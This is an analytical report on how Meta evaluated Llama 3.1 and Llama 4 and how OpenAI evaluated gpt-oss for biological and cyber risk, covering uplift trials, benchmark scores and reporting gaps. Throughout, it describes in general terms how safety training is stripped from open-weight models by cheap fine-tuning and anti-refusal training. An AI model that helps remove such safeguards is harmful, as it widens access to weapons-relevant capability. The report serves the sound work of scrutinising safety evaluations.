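Meta's critics argued that the trials could not have revealed a danger, mainly because Meta seemed to have tested a model that refused harmful requests and then published one that anybody could retrain. Not all of these critics believed that Llama 3.1 was dangerous. Other researchers thought that chatbots of that generation added little risk, whatever the trials had measured, because a written plan is only an early step towards a biological weapon.

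### Which version Meta tested

About a week after Llama 3.1's release, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote that Meta appeared to have tested only the version it had fine-tuned to be safe. Researchers had removed the safeguards from Llama 2, the previous generation, for $200. The group saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help with biological weapons once its safeguards were similarly removed, and called the result "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system".

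Removing safeguards was already getting cheaper. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, whose organisation had stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in minutes for 50 cents. Meta had also published the base model, which had not been fine-tuned.

Meta's papers only partly support the objection. For their phishing test, Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of Llama 3, so that refusals would not look like a lack of ability. The Center for AI Policy was therefore wrong about that test, which the main Llama 3 paper describes in less detail. But Wan and colleagues do not say that they used helpful-only versions in the human hacking trial. They report its results under the heading "without guardrail mitigations", and the guardrails they discuss are separate programs, such as Llama Guard, that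 filter a model's inputs and outputs. A model without those filters can still refuse. The appendix calls the model "unmoderated", which is just as ambiguous.

Refusals probably made little difference to the hackers. In the one exchange that Wan and colleagues reproduce, a participant asked about known weaknesses in a make of office printer and got a long answer. One of the experts they quote complained of too much help, and none mentions a refusal. In a separate automated test, though, the models generally refused the most serious requests for help with cyberattacks, so some participants may have been refused too.

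The objection applies more strongly to the planning trial, because safety training targets questions about biological and chemical weapons, and neither paper identifies the version the teams used. Suppose that an unrestricted model would improve plans by 0.8 standard deviations and that refusals halved that benefit. With 20 teams in each group, a trial would detect the full effect about seven times in ten, but the halved effect only about one time in four. Meta would need four times as many teams to detect the halved effect as reliably as the full effect.

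Testing only a helpful-only model also has a drawback, because the retraining can damage the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They recommend testing both versions.

Mowshowitz agreed with the Center for AI Policy about the tests but not about the danger. He wanted testers to have a version without safety training, and ideally to be able to fine-tune it and build software around it, because Meta was irreversibly releasing everything that people could make from the weights. He still thought the model was more than 99% likely to be safe enough, but he based this mostly on general experience with models of GPT-4's ability rather than on Meta's trials. He worried that Meta would keep releasing more capable models and that tests like these would miss the first dangerous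 one.

Joshua Saxe, an author of *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, replied to Ladish on Meta's behalf the day after the release. According to Mowshowitz, Saxe wrote that he respected Ladish's concerns and pointed to the security tests and the paper that Meta had just published. That paper doesn't settle the question for the hacking trial and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

### Why Meta could have been right anyway

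Llama 3.1 could have been safe to release even if Meta's trials proved little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin of the AI developer Cohere and twelve colleagues, makes the fullest case for this view, although it does not discuss Meta's trial. (Four of the thirteen work at Cohere or Mistral AI, which publish open-weight models themselves.)

Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. In the earliest, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. That study had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND and OpenAI included one in their studies and found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not make clear whether it was statistically significant. Peppin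 and colleagues concluded from these studies that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what internet access already allowed. A US national commission on biotechnology had reached the same view in January 2024.

These studies are less independent than they look, because one firm, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four. Peppin and colleagues also say that every comparison with the internet showed a non-significant increase, although their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. Including Meta's trial would have added another null result, from an unknown number of teams.

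Peppin and colleagues' argument about physical barriers does not depend on these small trials. Attackers with a good plan still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make an agent, and must then release it effectively. The researchers cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

How much such barriers reduce the danger depends on whom the model helps. To use invented figures, suppose that one group in ten can write a workable plan and one in a thousand of those can carry it out, so that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If a model doubles the number of workable plans and the new planners are as competent in the laboratory as the old ones, the risk doubles to two in 10,000, which is still small. If the model mostly helps beginners who would fail in the laboratory anyway, the number of successful attacks hardly changes.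 Peppin and colleagues' case is strongest in this second situation, where the groups that could carry out a plan don't need help writing one.

Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study linking better access to information with success at the later stages. Their table of obstacles to making dangerous pathogens rates one category as "high" and the other three as only "medium", so someone with part of the necessary training might be able to use a better plan.

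They also put the burden of proof on those who warn of a danger, quoting Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. OpenAI had taken nearly the opposite position after its GPT-4 trial, arguing that missing a dangerous model could do more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI's position seems better for an open-weight release, because the developer cannot correct a missed danger by withdrawing the model.

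Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the models then available and called it irresponsible to dismiss the risk altogether. By the time their article appeared in conference proceedings in June 2025, they could cite less reassuring results from newer systems. OpenAI had reported that its deep research system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology tests.

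### Two outside assessments of Llama 3.1 405B

Because Meta had published the weights, outsiders could examine the model themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the 405B model's results on seven measures of its ability to diagnose and correct problems in laboratory protocols. The model scored between 7% and 45%, and human experts scored between 38% and 85%. The model was below the experts on every measure, which supports Meta's conclusion.

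The 8-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter model from the same family on five of the seven tests. The larger model is unlikely to know less biology, so something else, such as refusals or badly formatted answers, may have lowered its scores. The researchers used the "instruct" version, which Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions and behave safely.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey judged the same model very differently. In a June 2025 preprint that RAND later published in revised form, they examined Llama 3.1 405B alongside GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They challenged the idea that text cannot convey the skills that weapons work requires. They identified "elements of success" in developing a biological weapon, including acquiring materials and performing technical procedures, and argued that language models can describe these in words. After working through an example,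 they concluded that all three models could already give a motivated user accurate guidance.

Brent and McKelvey's finding is compatible with Meta's null result, because they assessed the accuracy of the guidance, while Meta compared the plans of people who had a model with those of people who had only the internet. Accurate guidance adds little if people can find the same information in published papers, and people who receive it may still fail in the laboratory. However, the finding weakens Meta's inference from similar plans to low risk, because Meta's teams did no laboratory work.

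Brent and McKelvey called for better benchmarks based on the elements they had identified, so that developers could find and reduce such risks before release. They acknowledged in the preprint that it might already be too late for this to work. It was certainly too late for Llama 3.1, because people had been downloading the weights for almost a year.

### What Meta left out

Outsiders could test the model but could not check Meta's trial of it. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (June 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had published. They found most evaluations described in so little detail that they could do little more than take the companies' word for the results.

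One of Ho and Berg's examples comes from Anthropic, which in their view had published the most. Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" in a planning trial was a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet, who scored 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, so no model could reach the threshold unless scores could exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept the need for some secrecy, but neither that range nor a general account of who did the testing would help an attacker.

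Meta was in the middle of the eight developers Ho and Berg compared. They counted ten biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and judged Meta's work on Llama 4 less comprehensive than either company's. As far as they knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had done any biological evaluations.

Ho and Berg cited the Llama 3 trial as an example of a text-based study that cannot capture hands-on laboratory skill. Because such a study does not show whether anyone could do the laboratory work, sceptics can dismiss a finding of uplift and people worried about AI can dismiss a null result. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of hands-on skill, since virologists did not rank it far above other obstacles and some of the unwritten know-how behind laboratory work is not physical. They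 concluded that existing evaluations neither gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons nor ruled it out.

Two months later, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard that turns complaints of this kind into a checklist. They refined its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A developer gets one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Only information in the model report counts, so readers do not have to piece the evidence together from several documents.

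The table applies the most relevant criteria to Meta's account of its chemical and biological trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

| What STREAM asks for | What Meta's paper gives |
|---|---|
| The type of attacker and attack | Low- and moderate-skill teams planning chemical or biological attacks |
| An example task and answer, with dangerous details removed | Nothing |
| The markers' number, qualifications and affiliations | Their fields of expertise |
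| The marking method, and whether markers knew which answers involved the model | The method only |
| The exact model version and its active safeguards | The sizes of the two models |
| How the testers drew out the model's abilities | The tools and scientific papers available to the teams |
| Scores for the model and the comparison group, with margins of error | Nothing |
| The number and qualifications of people in the comparison group | General skill levels |
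| An overall conclusion and any disagreement about it | The conclusion only |

Meta's reporting was strongest in describing the threat and the tools, and weakest on results. One sentence about the model version would have settled the Center for AI Policy's objection without helping anyone plan an attack.

STREAM is only a rough guide here, since McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for human trials. For example, its checklist does not cover how researchers assign participants to groups, because benchmarks have no groups. A developer could therefore meet every criterion without disclosing whether it had randomised the teams, which Meta's paper also leaves unclear. The CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a model for STREAM, would fit better. STREAM also assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion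 by thoroughly describing a bad test.

Meta's omissions were partly typical of the industry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared more recent reports with the STREAM reporting standard and found that every developer did poorly at providing examples of test material and explaining how it had elicited the model's abilities.

### Meta's 2025 framework and Llama 4

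In February 2025, Meta published a general policy on dangerous models, the *Frontier AI Framework*, fulfilling a commitment it had made at the AI summit in Seoul the year before. The framework made uplift the test for release. Meta would release a model that gave no "significant uplift" towards carrying out any of its threat scenarios and hold back a model that did. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario if it could not reduce the risk.

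Meta set no numerical threshold for significant uplift because it judged that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough. Experts would assess each model, and senior managers would make the final decision. The framework defines significant uplift as a significant improvement on tasks needed for a catastrophe, so "significant" refers to the size of the effect, not statistical significance.

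In the framework, Meta also replaced the internet-only baseline of the 2024 trials, defining an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". With that baseline, small increases can add up across releases even if no single study shows much uplift.

The phrase "uniquely enable" raises a similar problem. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a few human experts, could do the same. Meta's glossary suggests that it would not, because it requires that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The Center also criticised Meta for requiring a model to have all the abilities needed for a scenario, since help with one important step might be enough to make an attack feasible. Meta reasoned that any essential step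 the model could not help with would remain a barrier. That holds only for attackers who cannot get past the barrier by other means, such as recruiting somebody with the missing skill.

In some respects the framework went further than the 2024 trials. One of its scenarios has people with low or moderate skills consistently carrying out complex laboratory procedures, whereas the earlier teams had only written plans. But Meta said only that closer assessment "may include" uplift studies. It also promised to prepare the tested model to account for the tools and software an attacker might add. That passage does not mention training away the model's refusals, the omission critics had complained about seven months earlier.

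In the accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta argued that publishing models improves risk assessment because the wider community can test them independently. The outside work on Llama 3.1 405B supports this. But outsiders can run these tests only after Meta has published the weights, when a bad result can no longer change the decision to release them.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its first major open-weight release under the framework. In a model card passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies, Meta describes regular red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and early work with outside specialists. Meta says it pays special attention to chemical, biological and related weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. That July, the Future of Life Institute compared developers and noted that some had reported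 how their models ranked under their own safety frameworks, but it listed no such ranking for Meta. Readers therefore had less information about Llama 4 than about Llama 3, for which Meta had at least described the design of a trial.

Meta later adopted the practice its critics had asked for. In 2026, it announced that it evaluates models before and after applying safeguards, and that the same standards cover open releases. It also promised reports with its test results, the reasons for its release decisions and any remaining limitations. In April 2026, it published one such report for Muse Spark, a model released in its own assistant, Meta AI.

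## How OpenAI designed its test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking, a process they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They then tested the result. This addressed the main complaint about Meta's trials, that Meta seemed to have tested a model that still refused. OpenAI used benchmarks, which a model answers by itself, instead of a human trial, so the study did not directly measure uplift.

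In March 2024, well before it tested gpt-oss, OpenAI (2024) argued in a submission to a US government consultation that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. In the same submission, it cited its GPT-4 trial as having found no significant marginal risk, though it had acknowledged two months earlier that the trial could reveal only very large effects.

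OpenAI adopted the recommendation as policy in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) committed the company to testing versions of its models that rarely refuse, and to fine-tuning models if it planned to release their weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. The paper criticises earlier open releases, including Llama 3, for reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. That description leaves out Meta's two human trials.

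### Two questions with different baselines

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the High capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

A model reaches High when it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, such a model would meaningfully help novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat, beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, it would remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks,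 for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI also tracks whether models could speed up AI research, but it did not fine-tune gpt-oss for that because it thought the model was nowhere near High in that area.

The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so comparing against it measures all the help that chatbots have added since. The comparison with open models measures only what gpt-oss added to the models available in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues wanted both comparisons because small increases across a series of open releases could add up to High capability, and only a fixed baseline would reveal this.

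OpenAI requires a model that reaches its High threshold to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment. It could not rely on refusals or monitoring after publishing the weights, so it probably could not have released gpt-oss if it had found that the model reached High. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer has released a High model with weaker protections, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI therefore could not have justified releasing a High model just by showing that similar open models already existed.

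OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decided whether gpt-oss had reached High. It reviewed the tests by Wallace and colleagues and concluded that the model had not.

### The assumed attacker

The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for training models, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but can do substantial further training on a published model.

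The attacker's budget and the cost of training gpt-oss-120b are both seven-figure sums. Training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. The attacker therefore differs from a developer less in the budget for a final training run than in the knowledge, data and experiments that come before it.

Wallace and colleagues studied two kinds of malicious fine-tuning that such an attacker might use:

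- **Anti-refusal training** rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. The altered gpt-oss refused almost none of them, and the researchers found that this training could preserve the model's general abilities.
- **Capability training** improves the model in a dangerous field. OpenAI trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

For both, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives rewards for good attempts. It used the same training system that it uses for its own reasoning models. OpenAI described the procedure only in general terms and did not release the altered models.

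The researchers tested the version with anti-refusal training separately from the versions with capability training, so readers can see how much of a change in score came from removing refusals and how much from capability training. Readers could not separate these effects in Meta's papers.

A test of this kind can show only what the testers managed to achieve, which may fall short of the worst case in the paper's title. OpenAI's own policy is to treat any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple. They also did not try adding back the hazardous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Few attackers have a training system as good as OpenAI's, so the result is probably a high estimate of what an attacker could have done soon after the release. It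 is a less reliable guide to what attackers could do years later with better methods.

The scenario also leaves out some plausible routes to a dangerous model. Biological skill is useful for ordinary science, so training a model for legitimate research could also make it more dangerous. METR (2025), an evaluation organisation that reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then download the improved model without the skills or money assumed in the scenario.

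### The comparison models

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, a commercial search product and its own closed model o3. The table shows how OpenAI prepared each one for its main biology tests.

| Model | Weights | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | Tested as released, after anti-refusal training, and after capability training with browsing |
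| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | Open | No fine-tuning or browsing, but prompts to get round refusals |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Closed | Used as a finished product with browsing |
| OpenAI o3 | Closed | Version without refusals, with browsing |

Wallace and colleagues used Perplexity Deep Research to represent an open model already adapted to search the web. They inferred from press coverage and public remarks by Perplexity's chief executive that the company had built it on DeepSeek R1. They did not know whether Perplexity had fine-tuned the model or only added software around it, so the product gives a rough idea of what such changes can do.

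OpenAI used o3 to estimate what an attacker could already get from a closed model by tricking it into answering or by splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. Where it could, OpenAI also compared the models with human experts in biology.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. It used the ordinary version of o3 because that version refused only 0.7% of the time. OpenAI had judged even its most capable models to be well below its High capability threshold in this field. Leaving out other open models makes sense if the absolute risk was low, but OpenAI therefore did not measure what gpt-oss added to the open models that hackers already had.

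OpenAI also added open models to its comparison during the study. It began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main one, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when their developers released them. It cited these two additions as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier in biology. Updating the baseline was reasonable, but the same model would have looked like a bigger advance if OpenAI had released it a few months earlier.

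### Why the rivals look weaker than they were

OpenAI put the altered gpt-oss through malicious fine-tuning but did not do the same to any of the rival open models. Wallace and colleagues say that they lacked the capacity to retrain every one, and acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The effect on the comparison is:

observed lead of gpt-oss = lead under equal treatment + improvement the rival missed

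In a hypothetical example, the altered gpt-oss scores 64% on a test and an unaltered rival scores 60%. If the same training would have raised the rival to 63%, only one point of the four-point lead reflects a difference between the models. Unless the training would have made the rival worse, the observed lead is at least as large as it would be if both models had received the training.

This bias favors gpt-oss, which makes it harder to reach OpenAI's conclusion that the model added little. As Wallace and colleagues argue, if an unaltered rival matches a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for the test, the rival is probably at least as capable. The bias is a problem mainly where gpt-oss scored higher, because readers cannot tell whether the model was better or had only received more training.

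The rival models could have improved a lot if OpenAI had applied its full procedure to them too. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on biochemical and cyber capabilities. They found that dangerous capabilities rose substantially after safeguards were removed, and rose more in larger models. Some of that increase may have come simply from ending refusals, and OpenAI had already used prompts to get around the rival models' refusals. Applying the full procedure to just one rival, such as DeepSeek R1-0528, would have given a direct estimate of how much the comparison understated that model's capabilities.

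OpenAI also compared the rivals with gpt-oss as released and without browsing. This comparison is fairer in most respects, but it disadvantages gpt-oss on one set of questions about biological attacks. The released gpt-oss scored zero on these because it refused to answer, while the rivals received prompts that got round their refusals. Comparing unaltered models also cannot show whether gpt-oss would improve more than its rivals if attackers fine-tuned all of them.

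### A reference model close to the threshold

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss stayed below High partly by comparing it with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in April 2025. If the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should have been below High too.

When OpenAI released o3, it wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected models to cross this threshold in the near future. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company's head of safety systems expected some of o3's successors to cross it.

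On 17 July, 19 days before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent, a new system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It made the decision as a precaution because the system was slightly better than models already near the High threshold, and several small improvements could together move a model past it.

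o3 was a better reference than the newer ChatGPT Agent for showing that gpt-oss was below High, because a model could be weaker than ChatGPT Agent and still be High. OpenAI had classified o3 as below High, so a model weaker than o3 should also be below High, provided that the classification was correct and the tests ranked gpt-oss and o3 correctly.

If o3 was only just below High, an attacker who improved gpt-oss slightly more than OpenAI did could have raised it to High. Outsiders cannot tell how far below High o3 was because, as METR points out, OpenAI has not published clear criteria for that level.

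Some of the benchmarks may also be poor at distinguishing models that OpenAI treats as High from those it does not. OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High but not o3, yet SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that the two performed about equally on tasks where finding and combining sources helped little. ChatGPT Agent did better on tasks where it helped a lot. On ten questions that relied on extensive literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong, ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. On OpenAI's standard virology test, however, ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models.

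OpenAI's decisions about ChatGPT Agent and gpt-oss are consistent if gpt-oss was weaker than o3. But if its judgement proved wrong, OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss after release as it could ChatGPT Agent, which is a reason to require a wider safety margin for an open model. OpenAI did not say what margin it required. The problem arises only in biology, because OpenAI judged both o3 and ChatGPT Agent to be below High in cybersecurity.

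### What benchmarks can show about people

For biology, OpenAI defines High by what novices can do with a model that they could not do with the tools of 2021. Measuring this directly would require comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the older tools. OpenAI tested neither group and instead used benchmarks of skills an attacker would probably need, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, working out why an experiment failed and knowing things scientists rarely write down. Most of the questions were harmless substitutes for the dangerous task.

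A poor score on such a test is some evidence against uplift, because an attack will probably fail if neither the novice nor the model can solve an essential problem. A good score is harder to interpret, because a novice may not be able to use the model's answers.

Comparing a model with experts can also make it look less useful to novices than it is. Suppose experts answer 60% of the questions on a test correctly, novices with 2021 tools answer 10%, and the model answers 40%. The model scores well below the experts, but a novice who copied its answers would answer four times as many questions correctly as one with 2021 tools. A score below the expert level is therefore reassuring only if a novice would need close to expert ability to succeed.

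The benchmarks match the cybersecurity threshold more closely, because a model can reach High by carrying out attacks without human help. OpenAI had gpt-oss attempt capture-the-flag challenges and attacks on simulated networks by itself. These are easier than attacks on real companies, so failure suggests that the model lacks skills it would need for an autonomous attack. The tests do not measure whether having the model makes a person a better hacker, which was the question in Meta's hacking trial.

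Benchmarks are much more practical than human trials for comparing several models. A trial comparing just the altered gpt-oss, the three open rivals and o3 would need about 315 people, or 63 per model, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between any two models, before correcting for the number of comparisons. OpenAI's policy allows laboratory studies with people when its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, but doesn't require them if a model stays below the company's internal limits on the automated tests.

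In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the abstract of the later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they wrote instead that the results had led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. That may well be true, but a comparison of test scores is not enough to show it, since harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack.

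## What the fine-tuned gpt-oss could do in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b were good at answering written questions about biology, including ones about biological attacks. They were much worse at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, and the version trained for hacking was hardly better than the released model. The scores date from the summer of 2025, and newer models have scored much higher. They are now useful mainly for judging whether they supported OpenAI's conclusions.

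### Four internal biology tests

OpenAI wrote two of its four main biology tests with Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had worked on its GPT-4 trial. Tacit Knowledge consists of multiple-choice questions about things that specialists know but rarely publish, and faults that people usually recognise only after trying the procedure themselves. In Gryphon Free Response, the model writes long answers about the five stages of a biological attack. Another language model marks the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI compared this marking with a biosecurity expert's judgement.

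The other two tests cover laboratory troubleshooting. ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions, each describing a published procedure with a serious mistake and the result of following it. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI blocked websites where a browsing model could have looked up the original. For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used that are not available online, then added errors of the kind people learn to spot through practice. OpenAI scored the models on 52 of the resulting questions.

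The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues reported. Each of the first four rows adds something to the row above it.

| | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| + refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| + browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| + biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
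| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, no refusals, browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Wallace and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or recalculating a score on many random resamples of the results. Some intervals were several percentage points wide, so gaps of a point or two in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

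The altered model and o3 were effectively level on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that the altered model was one point better on that test and worse on the other three. However, o3 is about a point ahead on Tacit Knowledge in the table, and also in OpenAI's model card, which used the final release version of gpt-oss rather than a slightly earlier one. On the two troubleshooting tests, o3 was clearly better, by 11 points and 6.5 points.

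### Which experts?

The human expert scores on the four tests aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. On Tacit Knowledge, the 80% is a consensus score, which OpenAI calculated by taking the answer that most experts chose for each question. A group's most common answer is often better than the answers of nearly all its members, because they make different mistakes. In the model card, OpenAI also reports that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model in the comparison scored higher than that.

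On TroubleshootingBench, by contrast, the 36.4% baseline is the score of an individual at the 80th percentile. If OpenAI had used the same kind of baseline for Tacit Knowledge, even the released version of gpt-oss would have passed it. An individual's score also seems the more natural comparison, since an attacker who recruited a specialist would usually get one person, not a panel.

OpenAI's two documents describe the 54% human baseline on ProtocolQA differently. Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile, while the model card lists it as the consensus of 19 scientists and gives a median of 42%. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2%, well below both 54% and 42%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. The TroubleshootingBench baseline comes from only 12 experts, so one or two people's scores determine the 80th percentile.

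On Gryphon Free Response, every model that answered scored more than three times as high as the experts. The format probably explains part of this, because answers earn rubric credit for each relevant point and language models produce long, thorough answers in seconds. Scoring three times as high doesn't mean the models knew three times as much as a specialist. But this is the only one of the four tests that deals directly with attacks, and OpenAI acknowledged that gpt-oss showed "notable strength" in answering questions about harm scenarios. The reassuring evidence in OpenAI's case came from the troubleshooting tests, where the model did badly.

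### What the extra training added

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. On Gryphon Free Response, removing refusals raised the score from 0 to 62.5%, browsing added 4.4 points, and biology training added another 4.6. On Tacit Knowledge, browsing added 8.4 points and biology training added 0.3. Biology training added 2.6 and 1.1 points on the two troubleshooting tests.

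These gains are small for a hypothetical attacker with a seven-figure budget. OpenAI prepared extra training material on finding mistakes in procedures because its early experiments showed that the model fell furthest short of experts there, but the final model scored only 1.7 points higher on ProtocolQA than the released one. Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer each question many times independently and took the most common answer, but this did not help on Tacit Knowledge or troubleshooting.

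The model may have had little hidden ability left to bring out. It had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues had expected targeted gains, not dramatic ones. Alternatively, the training material may have been too small or too narrow, in which case a better-prepared attacker might get further.

The results also make attackers with less money a greater concern. If the expensive part of malicious fine-tuning adds only a few points, someone who downloads a copy with the refusals already removed and connects it to a search tool has most of the capability of a well-funded attacker.

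### Four tests from SecureBio

SecureBio, a non-profit, supplied four more tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with pathogens that experts selected. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods, and World-Class Biology has 70 open-ended questions that only a few specialists could answer. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting experiments with viruses. Human experts average 22% on the original VCT, which includes images. Because gpt-oss can't process images, OpenAI used 101 questions that don't need them.

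SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* cautions that VCT does not measure hazardousness as such. The test covers standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work. A high score means a model can give specialised advice, which would help with a dangerous virus as well as a harmless one.

Averaging across the four tests, Wallace and colleagues found that the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. (The latter was the commercial product Perplexity Deep Research.) Here are the percentages for the three tests of knowledge:

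| | Human Pathogen | Molecular Biology | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| + browsing | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| + biology training | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, no browsing | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, no refusals, browsing | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

The biology training did not meaningfully improve scores on the three tests from outside OpenAI. Scores fell slightly on two and rose by 0.3 points on the third, whereas they had risen on all four of OpenAI's own tests. Some of the training material resembled those internal tests, and OpenAI had also developed some of it with Gryphon, so the training may have taught the model to answer a particular style of question more than it taught biology. This is a good reason to include tests from outside the company.

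The comparison with o3 matters more because OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was below its High capability threshold relied on the altered model being weaker than o3, which OpenAI had described as "on the cusp" of that threshold. The altered model was weaker on troubleshooting in the internal tests. On the three tests above, it averaged 50.1% to o3's 50.4% and was ahead on two of them. SecureBio's wider assessment, which also included design tasks and manual questioning by experts, placed it below o3 in reliability and depth. The altered gpt-oss was therefore probably weaker overall, but the margin was small for a release that OpenAI could not reverse.

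All of these scores look modest today. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a closed OpenAI model from 2026 reached 68% on World-Class Biology and beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

### Halving the biology data

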